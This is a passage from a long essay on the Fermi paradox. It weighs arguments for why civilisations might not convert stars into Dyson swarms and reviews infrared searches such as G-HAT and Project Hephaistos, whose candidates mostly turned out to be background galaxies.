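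Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, doubt that findings about cities apply to whole civilisations. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, crime rises more slowly than population (β ≈ 0.87). They also argue that historical collapses were local. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived and prospered. Societies can learn from one another's crises, and future governments may be better at preventing them. They don't claim that continued growth is likely, but their argument needs only a small chance of it, because a few successes would undermine burnout as an explanation for the silence.

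The mechanism also seems to apply to one planet at a time. Wong and Bartlett attribute the high value of β to the number of contacts between people in large cities. Colonies several light years apart would wait years for every reply, so there is little reason to expect them all to burn out together. To prevent expansion, burnout would have to happen before a civilisation founded its first self-sufficient colony. An awakened civilisation might even found a distant colony as a backup, to help its stable society survive.

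### Peaceful survivors and city-states

Sagan and Newman's argument that only peaceful civilisations survive relies on a selection effect rather than a universal barrier. An essay in the online journal Cato Unbound notes that Sagan had an obvious political motive, since he was warning humanity about nuclear war. Extending the warning to every species also let him keep his high estimates of how often intelligence evolves.

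Even if only peaceful species survive, they might still build on every lifeless world they could reach, because settling an empty star system isn't an act of aggression. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that survivors would displace existing civilisations than to doubt that they would expand or convert stars.

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a broader case against expansion. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads indefinitely, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its own planetary system and concentrates on using its resources well. He thinks advanced civilisations will generally be city-states, partly because the urge to spread comes from natural selection, and uploads and robots would have no genes to pass on and no need to fill an ecological niche. A large territory would also slow communication, and the forces needed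 to conquer it could make a dictatorship at home more likely.

A city-state would also not have to leave when its star died. Fusion releases less than 1 per cent of a star's mass as energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the remnant, such as a white dwarf or black hole, could supply at least ten times as much. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) links this idea to the sustainability solution and allows that such civilisations might spread very slowly.

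Ćirković's city-state doesn't expand, but it would still convert its own star system, because he defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy resources of its home system. He also expects it to be so efficient that it would be almost invisible. That is doubtful for a civilisation running on a whole star's light, because all the energy must still leave as waste heat.

Ćirković argues persuasively against a biological urge to colonise, but there are other reasons to gather resources. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* extends the instrumental argument to alien civilisations, and it applies equally to beings without genes. Ćirković also notes that there have been countless city-states but no more than about two dozen imperial powers, although he calls this his weakest argument. It may even work against him, since those few empires absorbed a great many city-states.

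### Enough energy, or no new inventions

Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and his colleagues question whether anyone would need a star's output. In a 2024 paper described by Centauri Dreams, they find that a population of 30 billion with a high standard of living would use much less energy than the sunlight falling on its planet. A rough calculation supports this. If each person used 10 kilowatts, about as much as the average American, the total would be 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Kopparapu and his colleagues conclude that Dyson spheres might be unnecessary, and that a civilisation might settle a few nearby systems without spanning the galaxy.

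This answers Dyson's Malthusian premise well by showing that a growing population could live comfortably without surrounding its star. But it counts only people's needs. A reader of the article observed that AI increases energy demand even if the population is stable, and SpaceX's application is an example. Like any conclusion that relies on agents having limited wants, this one holds only while nobody acquires a use for unlimited computing.

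The astronomer Robin Corbet thinks technology may stop improving before anyone can build on that scale. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (Corbet 2025) proposes a principle of "radical mundanity", which prefers the least extraordinary explanation for why we haven't detected other civilisations. On this view, the Galaxy would contain a moderate number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, with technology somewhat better than ours but far short of a Dyson sphere. Corbet cites two signs that progress may be slowing: a study that found papers and patents becoming less disruptive, and slowing growth in supercomputer performance.

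The objection about exceptions would not apply to a true physical limit, because such a limit would constrain every species, whatever its culture. But Corbet's evidence covers only a few decades on one planet, and AI has advanced rapidly since he wrote. The limit would also have to prevent even a modest Dyson swarm, which breaks no known law of physics.

Corbet adds boredom and fear as reasons why nobody has sent probes everywhere. Explorers would find much the same technology in each new civilisation, while their own intelligent probes could still turn dangerous. He supposes that they lose interest after meeting 100 other civilisations. By then, probes advancing at a thousandth of light speed would have spent nearly two million years covering about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

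These numbers are a problem for Corbet. If 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy before getting bored, every star system would, on average, be within range of about 100 of them. His best answer is that civilisations may detect one another's stray radio signals and lose interest before they build any probes. He acknowledges that the weakest part of his argument may be that it requires every civilisation either to stop exploring or never to send self-replicating probes.

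### Explorers and naturalists

Boredom would set in more slowly for a civilisation that valued knowledge for its own sake. Curiosity is a strong reason to travel, because a probe orbiting a planet can study its geology and life in ways that no distant telescope can. Exploration also takes very little material. Sending a ten-kilogram probe to each of the Galaxy's 10¹¹ stars would take a billion tonnes of material, equivalent to less than half a cubic kilometre of rock. Launching them all at 1 per cent of light speed would take about a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output, if no energy were wasted.

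The same curiosity is a reason not to turn the star systems the probes find into computers. An untouched system preserves evidence of how its planets formed. If it has life, it is also an independent, ongoing experiment in evolution. Explorers who dismantled the Earth three billion years ago could have recorded every microbe first, but they would never have learned about animals. A curious civilisation therefore has good reason to expand quietly and leave living worlds as they are.

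Scientific interest is a much stronger reason to leave some star systems alone than others. Corbet doubts that visiting many thousands of small red stars would teach anyone much. If he is right, the millionth barren system would have little scientific value, and a naturalist might preserve a representative sample and let others use the rest.

John Ball's zoo hypothesis of 1973 takes the naturalist's attitude further. As Haqq-Misra and Baum summarise it, an alien civilisation has set the Earth aside as a wildlife reserve and watches without interfering. In later versions, the watchers make themselves known once we reach a technological threshold. According to Kipping, Sagan and Newman suggested in 1983 that travellers might have bypassed the solar system because intelligence had evolved here.

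A rule that protected only intelligent species would not explain our survival, because the Earth had none for most of its history. The rule would have to cover planets that have only microbes, or that might one day have them. A reserve around the Earth also wouldn't explain why other stars look natural. The civilisations enforcing the rule would have to leave every star we can see unconverted, or fake our view, as in one version of the zoo hypothesis. Every visitor for billions of years would also have to obey the rule, which makes the hypothesis one of the explanations most vulnerable to a single exception. It is more believable if one power controls the whole region, but that power would already have expanded.

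### Turning inward, with a few backups

The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis of 2012 offers a different reason for civilisations to ignore the stars. He proposed that they turn inward, building ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers, and end in something like a black hole. His paper's title says that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe". Such a civilisation would still turn matter into computers, but it would have little use for distant stars.

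The difficulty is in the word "invariably". Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a civilisation could do almost all its computing at home and still send a few probes elsewhere as backups. He considers this rational if

pV > c,

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. Launching one of his 10-kilogram probes a year at 1 per cent of light speed would take about one part in 13 million of the energy humanity uses now, not counting the energy to build it. If survival were worth as much as everything else the budget could buy, a 1-in-13-million chance of disaster would be enough to justify the launch.

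The formula leaves out both the chance that the backups fail and any danger they create. The cost is so small that the danger could easily matter more. Ivliev proposes reducing the danger by limiting how often probes can copy themselves and letting the home civilisation shut them down, though a shutdown command would reach distant probes far too late.

Ivliev's "quiet expansion filter" combines two claims. The first is that once a civilisation can use AI to run and extend its industry in space with little help from its home planet, sending probes becomes so cheap and useful that not every civilisation would refuse. Ivliev therefore thinks that probably none in our part of the Galaxy ever reached that point, and he guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. The second claim is that civilisations that do expand will use little power and leave few traces. One probe a year would be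 enough to visit the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years in 10,000 years. If each probe then produced two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

Ivliev's two claims are in tension, because if expansion is as quiet as he expects, the empty sky is weak evidence that nobody has expanded. He replies that even quiet probes should have left some artefacts in the solar system, but he also says that searches for them remain underdeveloped. His explanation for why nobody has come is therefore weaker than his account of how civilisations might behave if they came. That account shows how they could spread across the Galaxy for sensible reasons and still convert hardly any of it.

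### Room for civilisations that do not exist yet

Restraint might also be a duty, and the case for this is fairly simple where other beings already live. Ćirković argues that taking resources from another intelligent species would be aggression, and that colonists would also damage worlds with only simple life. NASA acted on a small version of this concern when it changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. Ćirković allows that survival might justify displacing alien life, but thinks colonists could not claim this was necessary if they could live as a city-state instead.

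It is harder to say whether anyone should leave room for civilisations that have not evolved yet. One argument in favour is that if unborn people count morally, as the reasoning behind astronomical waste assumes, it is hard to see why unborn aliens should count less. We also benefited from such restraint, or from luck, because we could not have evolved if someone had taken the Earth apart first. If all civilisations had to agree on a rule before they knew which would come first, they might well choose one that left something for latecomers. A civilisation that leaves a star alone can also change its mind later, whereas conversion is very hard to undo.

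People with a person-affecting view can reply that preventing a species from ever existing wrongs nobody. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible may also reject the duty to leave stars for latecomers. A civilisation could fill a star system with good lives now, while an untouched system would probably never produce a civilisation. Even if it did, the newcomers might build the same computers a few billion years later. Another expanding civilisation might also take the star first.

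These objections make a duty to leave every star alone hard to defend. A narrower duty to spare living worlds and their surroundings is much more reasonable, because colonists would sacrifice so little. If one star system in 1,000 has life, and colonists leave each of these alone along with its ten nearest neighbours, they give up about 1 per cent of the Galaxy. A species could still evolve in one of these reserves, though it could complain that others had taken nearly everything before it arrived.

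### What could hold back the exceptions

A duty restrains only those who accept it, so some writers look for pressures that would also affect everyone else, such as expense. Ćirković expects interstellar travel always to be expensive, and notes that colonial empires probably cost Spain and Portugal more than they gained. The radio astronomer Frank Drake adds that founders might fear attack by colonies they could not control. Every civilisation would face similar physical obstacles to travel, so the argument from expense does not depend on a shared culture. But a civilisation with even a small part of a star's output could easily launch lightweight probes, and the fear of rebellion would mainly affect those who expect to care what happens at home.

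Diminishing returns could weaken the motive to turn stars into computers. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points to evidence that human well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, and argues that both old societies and AIs may have no good reason to colonise whole galaxies. Some computing problems also have diminishing returns. If each extra digit in a binary code doubles the work of guessing it, a computer using the Sun's entire output could crack codes 44 digits longer than one using as much energy as humanity does now. Using the output of the whole Milky Way would add only 35 more digits.

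If benefits grow logarithmically with the number of stars, the nth star adds about 0.43/n of the value of a tenfold increase. If taking each star used resources worth a millionth of that value, a civilisation would stop at around 430,000 stars, a tiny part of the Galaxy. However, self-replicating probes would need almost no resources from their makers after the first launch, so their makers would have to want them to stop. An agent that valued every extra digit of pi equally would have no diminishing returns. Vallstrom's argument implies that exceptions are less common, but doesn't rule them out.

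Shared ancestry could make exceptions even rarer. If all the civilisations in a galaxy descend from one cautious founder, their decisions are not independent, and the arithmetic in the table no longer applies. Wright and colleagues expect the inherited caution to fade, because colonies many light years apart cannot coordinate and will develop different cultures. They compare this with Europe, where most people had no interest in crossing the Atlantic before the 15th century, but small groups crossed anyway. Machines that copied their founder's goals accurately might drift less than people, but the founder's caution would still not restrain species that evolved separately.

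Enforcement is the strongest reply to the objection that a single exception to restraint is enough to fill a galaxy, because one early and determined police force may be enough to prevent it. Ćirković describes a proposal by Bob Parkinson in which efficient city-states contain any neighbour that tries to build an empire. Sagan and Newman suggested machines that would hunt down self-replicating probes. In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the enforcers are a network of cooperative civilisations, which outlast hostile ones because they defend one another and need to build weapons only when an attacker appears.

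Waiting for an attacker is risky because neither the warning nor the response can travel faster than light. Civilisations allied for mutual defence also might not object to someone settling empty stars. To prevent all conversion, enforcers would have to place watchers and weapons near every star that somebody might use before anyone else got there. Wright and colleagues similarly argue that machines scouring the Galaxy to destroy life would themselves amount to a civilisation spanning it. The enforcers could leave nearly every star untouched, but they would have to expand to do so, and the protection would last only as long as they kept to their original purpose.

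## Searching the sky for converted stars

Astronomers can check some claims about what civilisations do with stars, because a civilisation that uses starlight has to get rid of the energy afterwards. *Slysh haloes* lists only two ways to avoid giving it off as heat, storing it or beaming it away. A civilisation could not store a star's output for long. If every atom in Jupiter held one electronvolt, about as much as chemical storage allows, the Sun's total output would fill the planet in less than 20 years.

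### A dimmer star with too much infrared

A complete swarm around the Sun at a temperature of 300 kelvin would have a radius of

R = √(L / 4πσT⁴),

where L is the Sun's output and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. This comes to about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The swarm would give off as much power as the Sun does, but it would be brightest at a wavelength of 2,898/T microns, or just under 10 microns. The Sun is brightest at about half a micron, in visible light.

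A partial swarm would leave the star visible but slightly dimmer. The table shows how a 300-kelvin swarm would change the Sun's appearance from a distance.

| Share of sunlight the swarm catches | Visible light remaining | Brightness at 12 microns, compared with the bare Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7 times |
| 10% | 90% | 60 times |
| 50% | 50% | 300 times |
| 100% | none | 600 times |

Infrared light is a much better clue, because the Sun emits so little light at 12 microns that even a small swarm would outshine it at that wavelength.

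Natural dust around a star also produces extra infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Project Hephaistos II* that their model of a partial swarm is identical to a standard model of a thin disc of dust. Extra infrared is therefore weak evidence of a civilisation, though its absence is good evidence that a star has no large, warm swarm. The test also can't distinguish a swarm of computers from one of farms or factories.

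### Galaxies without the glow

The Ĝ survey (G-HAT, for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for galaxies full of enclosed stars. It used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 microns. The team examined about 100,000 galaxies that were large enough to appear as more than a point to WISE, and compared each galaxy's colours with a model in which aliens turn some fraction of the starlight into waste heat. No galaxy's colours fitted a fraction above 85 per cent, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*.

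*Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) calls these limits "weak", and a civilisation could have used four-fifths of a galaxy's starlight without exceeding them. The main difficulty is that galaxies forming many new stars contain a lot of warm dust. The Ĝ team expected to lower the limit to 50 per cent if further observations confirmed that the infrared came mainly from natural sources. They also found five spiral galaxies that glowed more in the infrared than their star formation seemed to explain, although unusual colours alone are poor evidence of aliens.

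In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set much tighter limits on a smaller sample of 19,617 nearby galaxies. For each galaxy, they assumed that all the light WISE recorded at 12 or 22 microns, plus a margin for error, was waste heat. For waste heat at 300 kelvin, the upper limit for the typical galaxy was 1.8 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. The limit was 21 per cent or lower for 95 per cent of the sample.

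They then estimated how common converted galaxies could be. If a fraction f of galaxies is converted, the chance of finding none in a sample of N is

(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN).

If a search of N stars or galaxies finds none that have been converted, the converted fraction is at most about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence, because a larger fraction would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Huang and colleagues conclude that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies, or about 1 in 6,200, could be turning at least 21 per cent of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvin.

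This last step is less secure than it looks, because N would leave out any converted galaxy. It includes only galaxies too faint in the infrared to hide that much waste heat, and about 1,000 galaxies in the sample are too bright to be included. The team had also removed others because their colours suggested a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, but a converted galaxy might have the same colours. They checked that putting these back hardly changes the limit, but they still assumed that none of them was converted. Dust probably explains the infrared light from nearly all of these galaxies. Unless we assume that none is converted, however, the data rule out this much conversion in only about 95 per cent of the sample, a much weaker result than 1 in 6,200.

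### Seven stars out of five million

Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for swarms around individual stars. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) used data on more than 100 million stars and counted those with extra infrared light to set upper limits on the share that could have partial swarms. In the most favourable case, the limit was about 1 star in 100,000. The true share could be far lower, or zero, because dust and overlapping sources also produce extra infrared.

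In the second paper, Suazo and colleagues looked for individual stars worth investigating. They combined WISE data with near-infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey and visible-light measurements from Gaia, a European satellite that also measures distances. Astronomers can use a star's distance to work out how much light it emits. The team calculated how swarms would change the brightness of 265 ordinary stars at each wavelength. The model swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and caught at least 10 per cent of the starlight. The team then applied a series of filters to the stars in the survey data.

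| Filter | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light years, with data from all three surveys | about 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 microns | about 320,000 |
| Brightness matches a swarm model to within about 20% | 11,243 |
| Not inside a glowing cloud, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or a blurred shape | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both 12 and 22 microns | 368 |
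| No obvious problem when a person inspects the images | 7 |

Young stars were a particular concern because they often have warm dust around them, so the team rejected stars whose light varied or showed signs of gas falling in. At the last stage, it rejected 328 of the 368 stars because their light overlapped with that of another object.

The seven survivors, labelled A to G, are red dwarfs (small, dim stars) about 470 to 900 light years away. The best-fitting swarms would catch 3 to 16 per cent of each star's light and have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin. Dust bright enough to produce this infrared light would be very unusual around a mature red dwarf, so the candidates deserved a closer look. Suazo and colleagues warned that it was "definitely premature" to attribute the infrared light to Dyson spheres.

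### The galaxies behind the stars

WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns, or about 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A galaxy behind a star can therefore add its infrared light to the star's. Hot dust-obscured galaxies cause the most trouble. In these galaxies, dust around a black hole that is pulling in matter absorbs most of the visible light and glows brightly at 12 and 22 microns, so the galaxy and a foreground star together look much like a Dyson swarm.

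Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the candidates' infrared was centred on the stars and searched older images for faint galaxies nearby. Their earlier radio observations had traced candidate G's infrared to a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Project Hephaistos has since added three candidates, H, I and J.

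In *Project Hephaistos IV*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared pictures. A swarm at the expected temperature would orbit within about 1 AU of either star, too close for Webb to distinguish the two. The images instead showed a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. At 15 microns, D's star supplied only about 2 per cent of the combined light from star and galaxy. Spectra showed both galaxies are billions of light years away, and neither star had any clear infrared excess of its own.

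The table gives the position in July 2026.

| Candidate | Evidence | Source of the extra infrared |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra | Background galaxies |
| G | Radio source more than 5 arcseconds from the star, where the infrared is centred | Background galaxy |
| B | Radio source and infrared both centred about 3 arcseconds from the star | Very likely a background galaxy |
| C | Faint galaxy 3.5 arcseconds from the star, where the infrared is centred | Very likely a background galaxy |
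| A | Radio source almost exactly in line with the star | Probably a background galaxy |
| H, J | Possible galaxies nearby, but not clearly matched to the infrared | Unclear |
| F, I | No likely galaxy found | Unknown |

F is the only one of the original seven without a likely natural explanation, but this is not much reason for excitement. D and E also looked clean in the older images, which could not separate the stars from the galaxies behind them.

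Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only about two stars. They estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a star at about 1 in 90,000, and multiplied it by the roughly 200,000 stars with clear signals at 12 and 22 microns. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that the calculation should not have started from those 200,000 stars, because some of them might have been too faint to detect at these wavelengths without a galaxy's light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars in the full sample gives about 60 cases. That is probably too many, because many of the galaxies would also be visible in ordinary light and fail other filters.

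Circles of that size around five million stars cover about 13 square degrees of sky, so one hidden galaxy in every two square degrees would be enough to explain all seven candidates. Astronomers have counted far fewer hot dust-obscured galaxies than this, but they counted only the brighter ones. Zackrisson and colleagues think fainter ones could be common enough.

Even if F also turns out to be a galaxy, dividing three by five million would not give a valid limit on the share of stars with swarms. The filters could have removed real swarms, for example if large panels made a star flicker. Several candidates also barely met the brightness requirement, so the search would have missed similar swarms around dimmer or more distant red dwarfs. The first paper's limit is weaker but safer, because it treats every star with enough extra infrared as one that might have a swarm.

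### What the searches would miss

A swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would supply 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses, but it could go unnoticed because the Hephaistos models begin at 10 per cent. In a typical galaxy from Huang and colleagues' sample, a civilisation could have enclosed well over a billion average stars without exceeding the limit.

Swarms that don't last are also easy to miss. If each of the five million Hephaistos stars had a complete swarm for 1,000 years, at some random time in the past five billion years, on average only one of those swarms would exist now. Collisions could destroy unsteered swarms much sooner, and the debris might look like ordinary dust to astronomers.

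A swarm around a feeding black hole would be hard to pick out. The surrounding gas and dust already glow in the infrared, and surveys often exclude such galaxies because of their colours. A quiet black hole causes less confusion but provides less light to collect. By Curtis and colleagues' figures, the one at the centre of the Milky Way emits around 10²⁹ watts, about a hundred-millionth of the Galaxy's starlight, so a swarm that captured all of the black hole's output would go unnoticed in a survey of whole galaxies. Curtis and colleagues add that a swarm's owners might hide by beaming their waste heat out along a black hole's natural jets, with some loss of efficiency. They recommend searching existing data for anomalies that standard methods would discard.

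### Slysh haloes

Very cold computers would escape all these searches. The astronomer Michael Garrett calls one possible form a "Slysh halo", after V. I. Slysh, who in 1985 proposed looking for cold Dyson spheres. It is a sparse swarm of thin sheets in the outer part of a planetary system, at about 5 to 28 kelvin. Around the Sun, sheets that cold would be roughly 100 to 3,000 AU out. The star would look normal, and the sheets would be brightest at wavelengths of about 100 to 600 microns, far beyond WISE's range.

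Wright favoured small, hot swarms because they need less building material, but Garrett thinks energy may be the tighter limit, which would favour cold ones. A civilisation that wanted only a fixed amount of computing would need less power at low temperatures and be even harder to find.

However, a colder swarm still emits the same total heat, spread over a larger area and at longer wavelengths. At 12 kelvin, each watt needs about 425 square metres of sheet. Garrett calculates that existing telescopes could detect a halo 33 light years away if it radiated 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. That is nearly four million times humanity's power use, but at 5 grams per square metre the sheets would weigh only about a fifth as much as Ceres. A halo using as much power as humanity does now would need a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet, and we couldn't detect it.

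Complete cold shells would be very easy to detect at the right wavelengths. The European Planck satellite, which mapped the sky at microwave and somewhat shorter wavelengths, could have detected one at 10 kelvin around a star like the Sun from about 8,000 light years away. Its catalogue might already list such a shell as a cold cloud. But sparse haloes are more plausible than complete shells, because even a complete swarm of thin sheets around the Sun at 12 kelvin would need about 40 per cent of Jupiter's mass, and a solid shell twice that.

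Ordinary dust is also cold, so astronomers would need several tests to tell a halo from dust. Dust grains emit less efficiently at longer wavelengths, while a halo's large sheets should emit about equally well at all wavelengths. A halo should also lack the spectral lines of gas, get colder with distance from the star in a predictable way, and move across the sky with the star. Three surveys of dust around several hundred nearby stars have suitable data, which Garrett plans to reanalyse. Until someone does, the surveys neither support nor rule out Slysh haloes.

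### What finding nothing implies

The searches so far have found no confirmed converted star or galaxy. There are at least four possible reasons:

- Converted systems are common and visible.
- They are common but hidden.
- They are rare.
- Civilisations that convert whole galaxies are spreading quickly but have not reached us.

A null result counts more strongly against a possibility the greater the chance that we would have found something by now if it were true. For the first possibility, that chance depends on what "common" means. The table uses Huang and colleagues' sample as reported and assumes that natural causes explain the galaxies they could not rule out.

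| Share of galaxies that are visibly converted | Chance of finding none among 19,617 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a billion |
| 1 in 6,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% |

Suppose someone starts by giving each of the four possibilities a 25 per cent chance, and takes "common and visible" to mean 1 galaxy in 1,000. After this result, the first possibility has almost no chance. The other three remain equally likely, at about a third each, because the survey would be expected to find nothing if any of them were true.

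If civilisations had filled 1 galaxy in 100, but fewer than 1 in 6,500 were visibly converted, more than 98 per cent of the filled galaxies would have to be hard to see. The idea that they are hidden therefore faces the same difficulty as explanations based on restraint, unless there is a physical reason for nearly every civilisation to hide. Efficient cold computing might provide one, and searches at longer wavelengths could test it.

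The result fits easily with converted stars being rare, but an infrared survey can't show why they would be. Intelligent life might rarely evolve, civilisations might rarely last, or they might travel widely without rebuilding the stars.

A civilisation that filled the Milky Way would probably have displaced us, so Project Hephaistos's star search mainly tests whether civilisations convert their own stars but expand little or not at all. Surveys of other galaxies better test whether civilisations fill galaxies with swarms.

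How much the null result rules out also depends on how long swarms last. If conversion were permanent, every nearby galaxy converted early enough for its glow to reach us would still be glowing, so fewer than 1 in 6,500 could ever have been converted. But if each galaxy glowed for only five million years, civilisations could have converted about 15 per cent of galaxies at some time in the past five billion years without exceeding the same limit. The null result is therefore strongest as evidence against the strongest form of the attractor claim, in which conversion is common, visible and permanent.

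Fast expanders are much harder to test for, because their frontiers reach us soon after they come into view. A frontier travelling at 90 per cent of light speed from 270 million light years away, the typical distance in Huang and colleagues' sample, would arrive only about 30 million years after we could first see it set out. Most of Olson's scenarios also predict that a survey of our own neighbourhood would find none.
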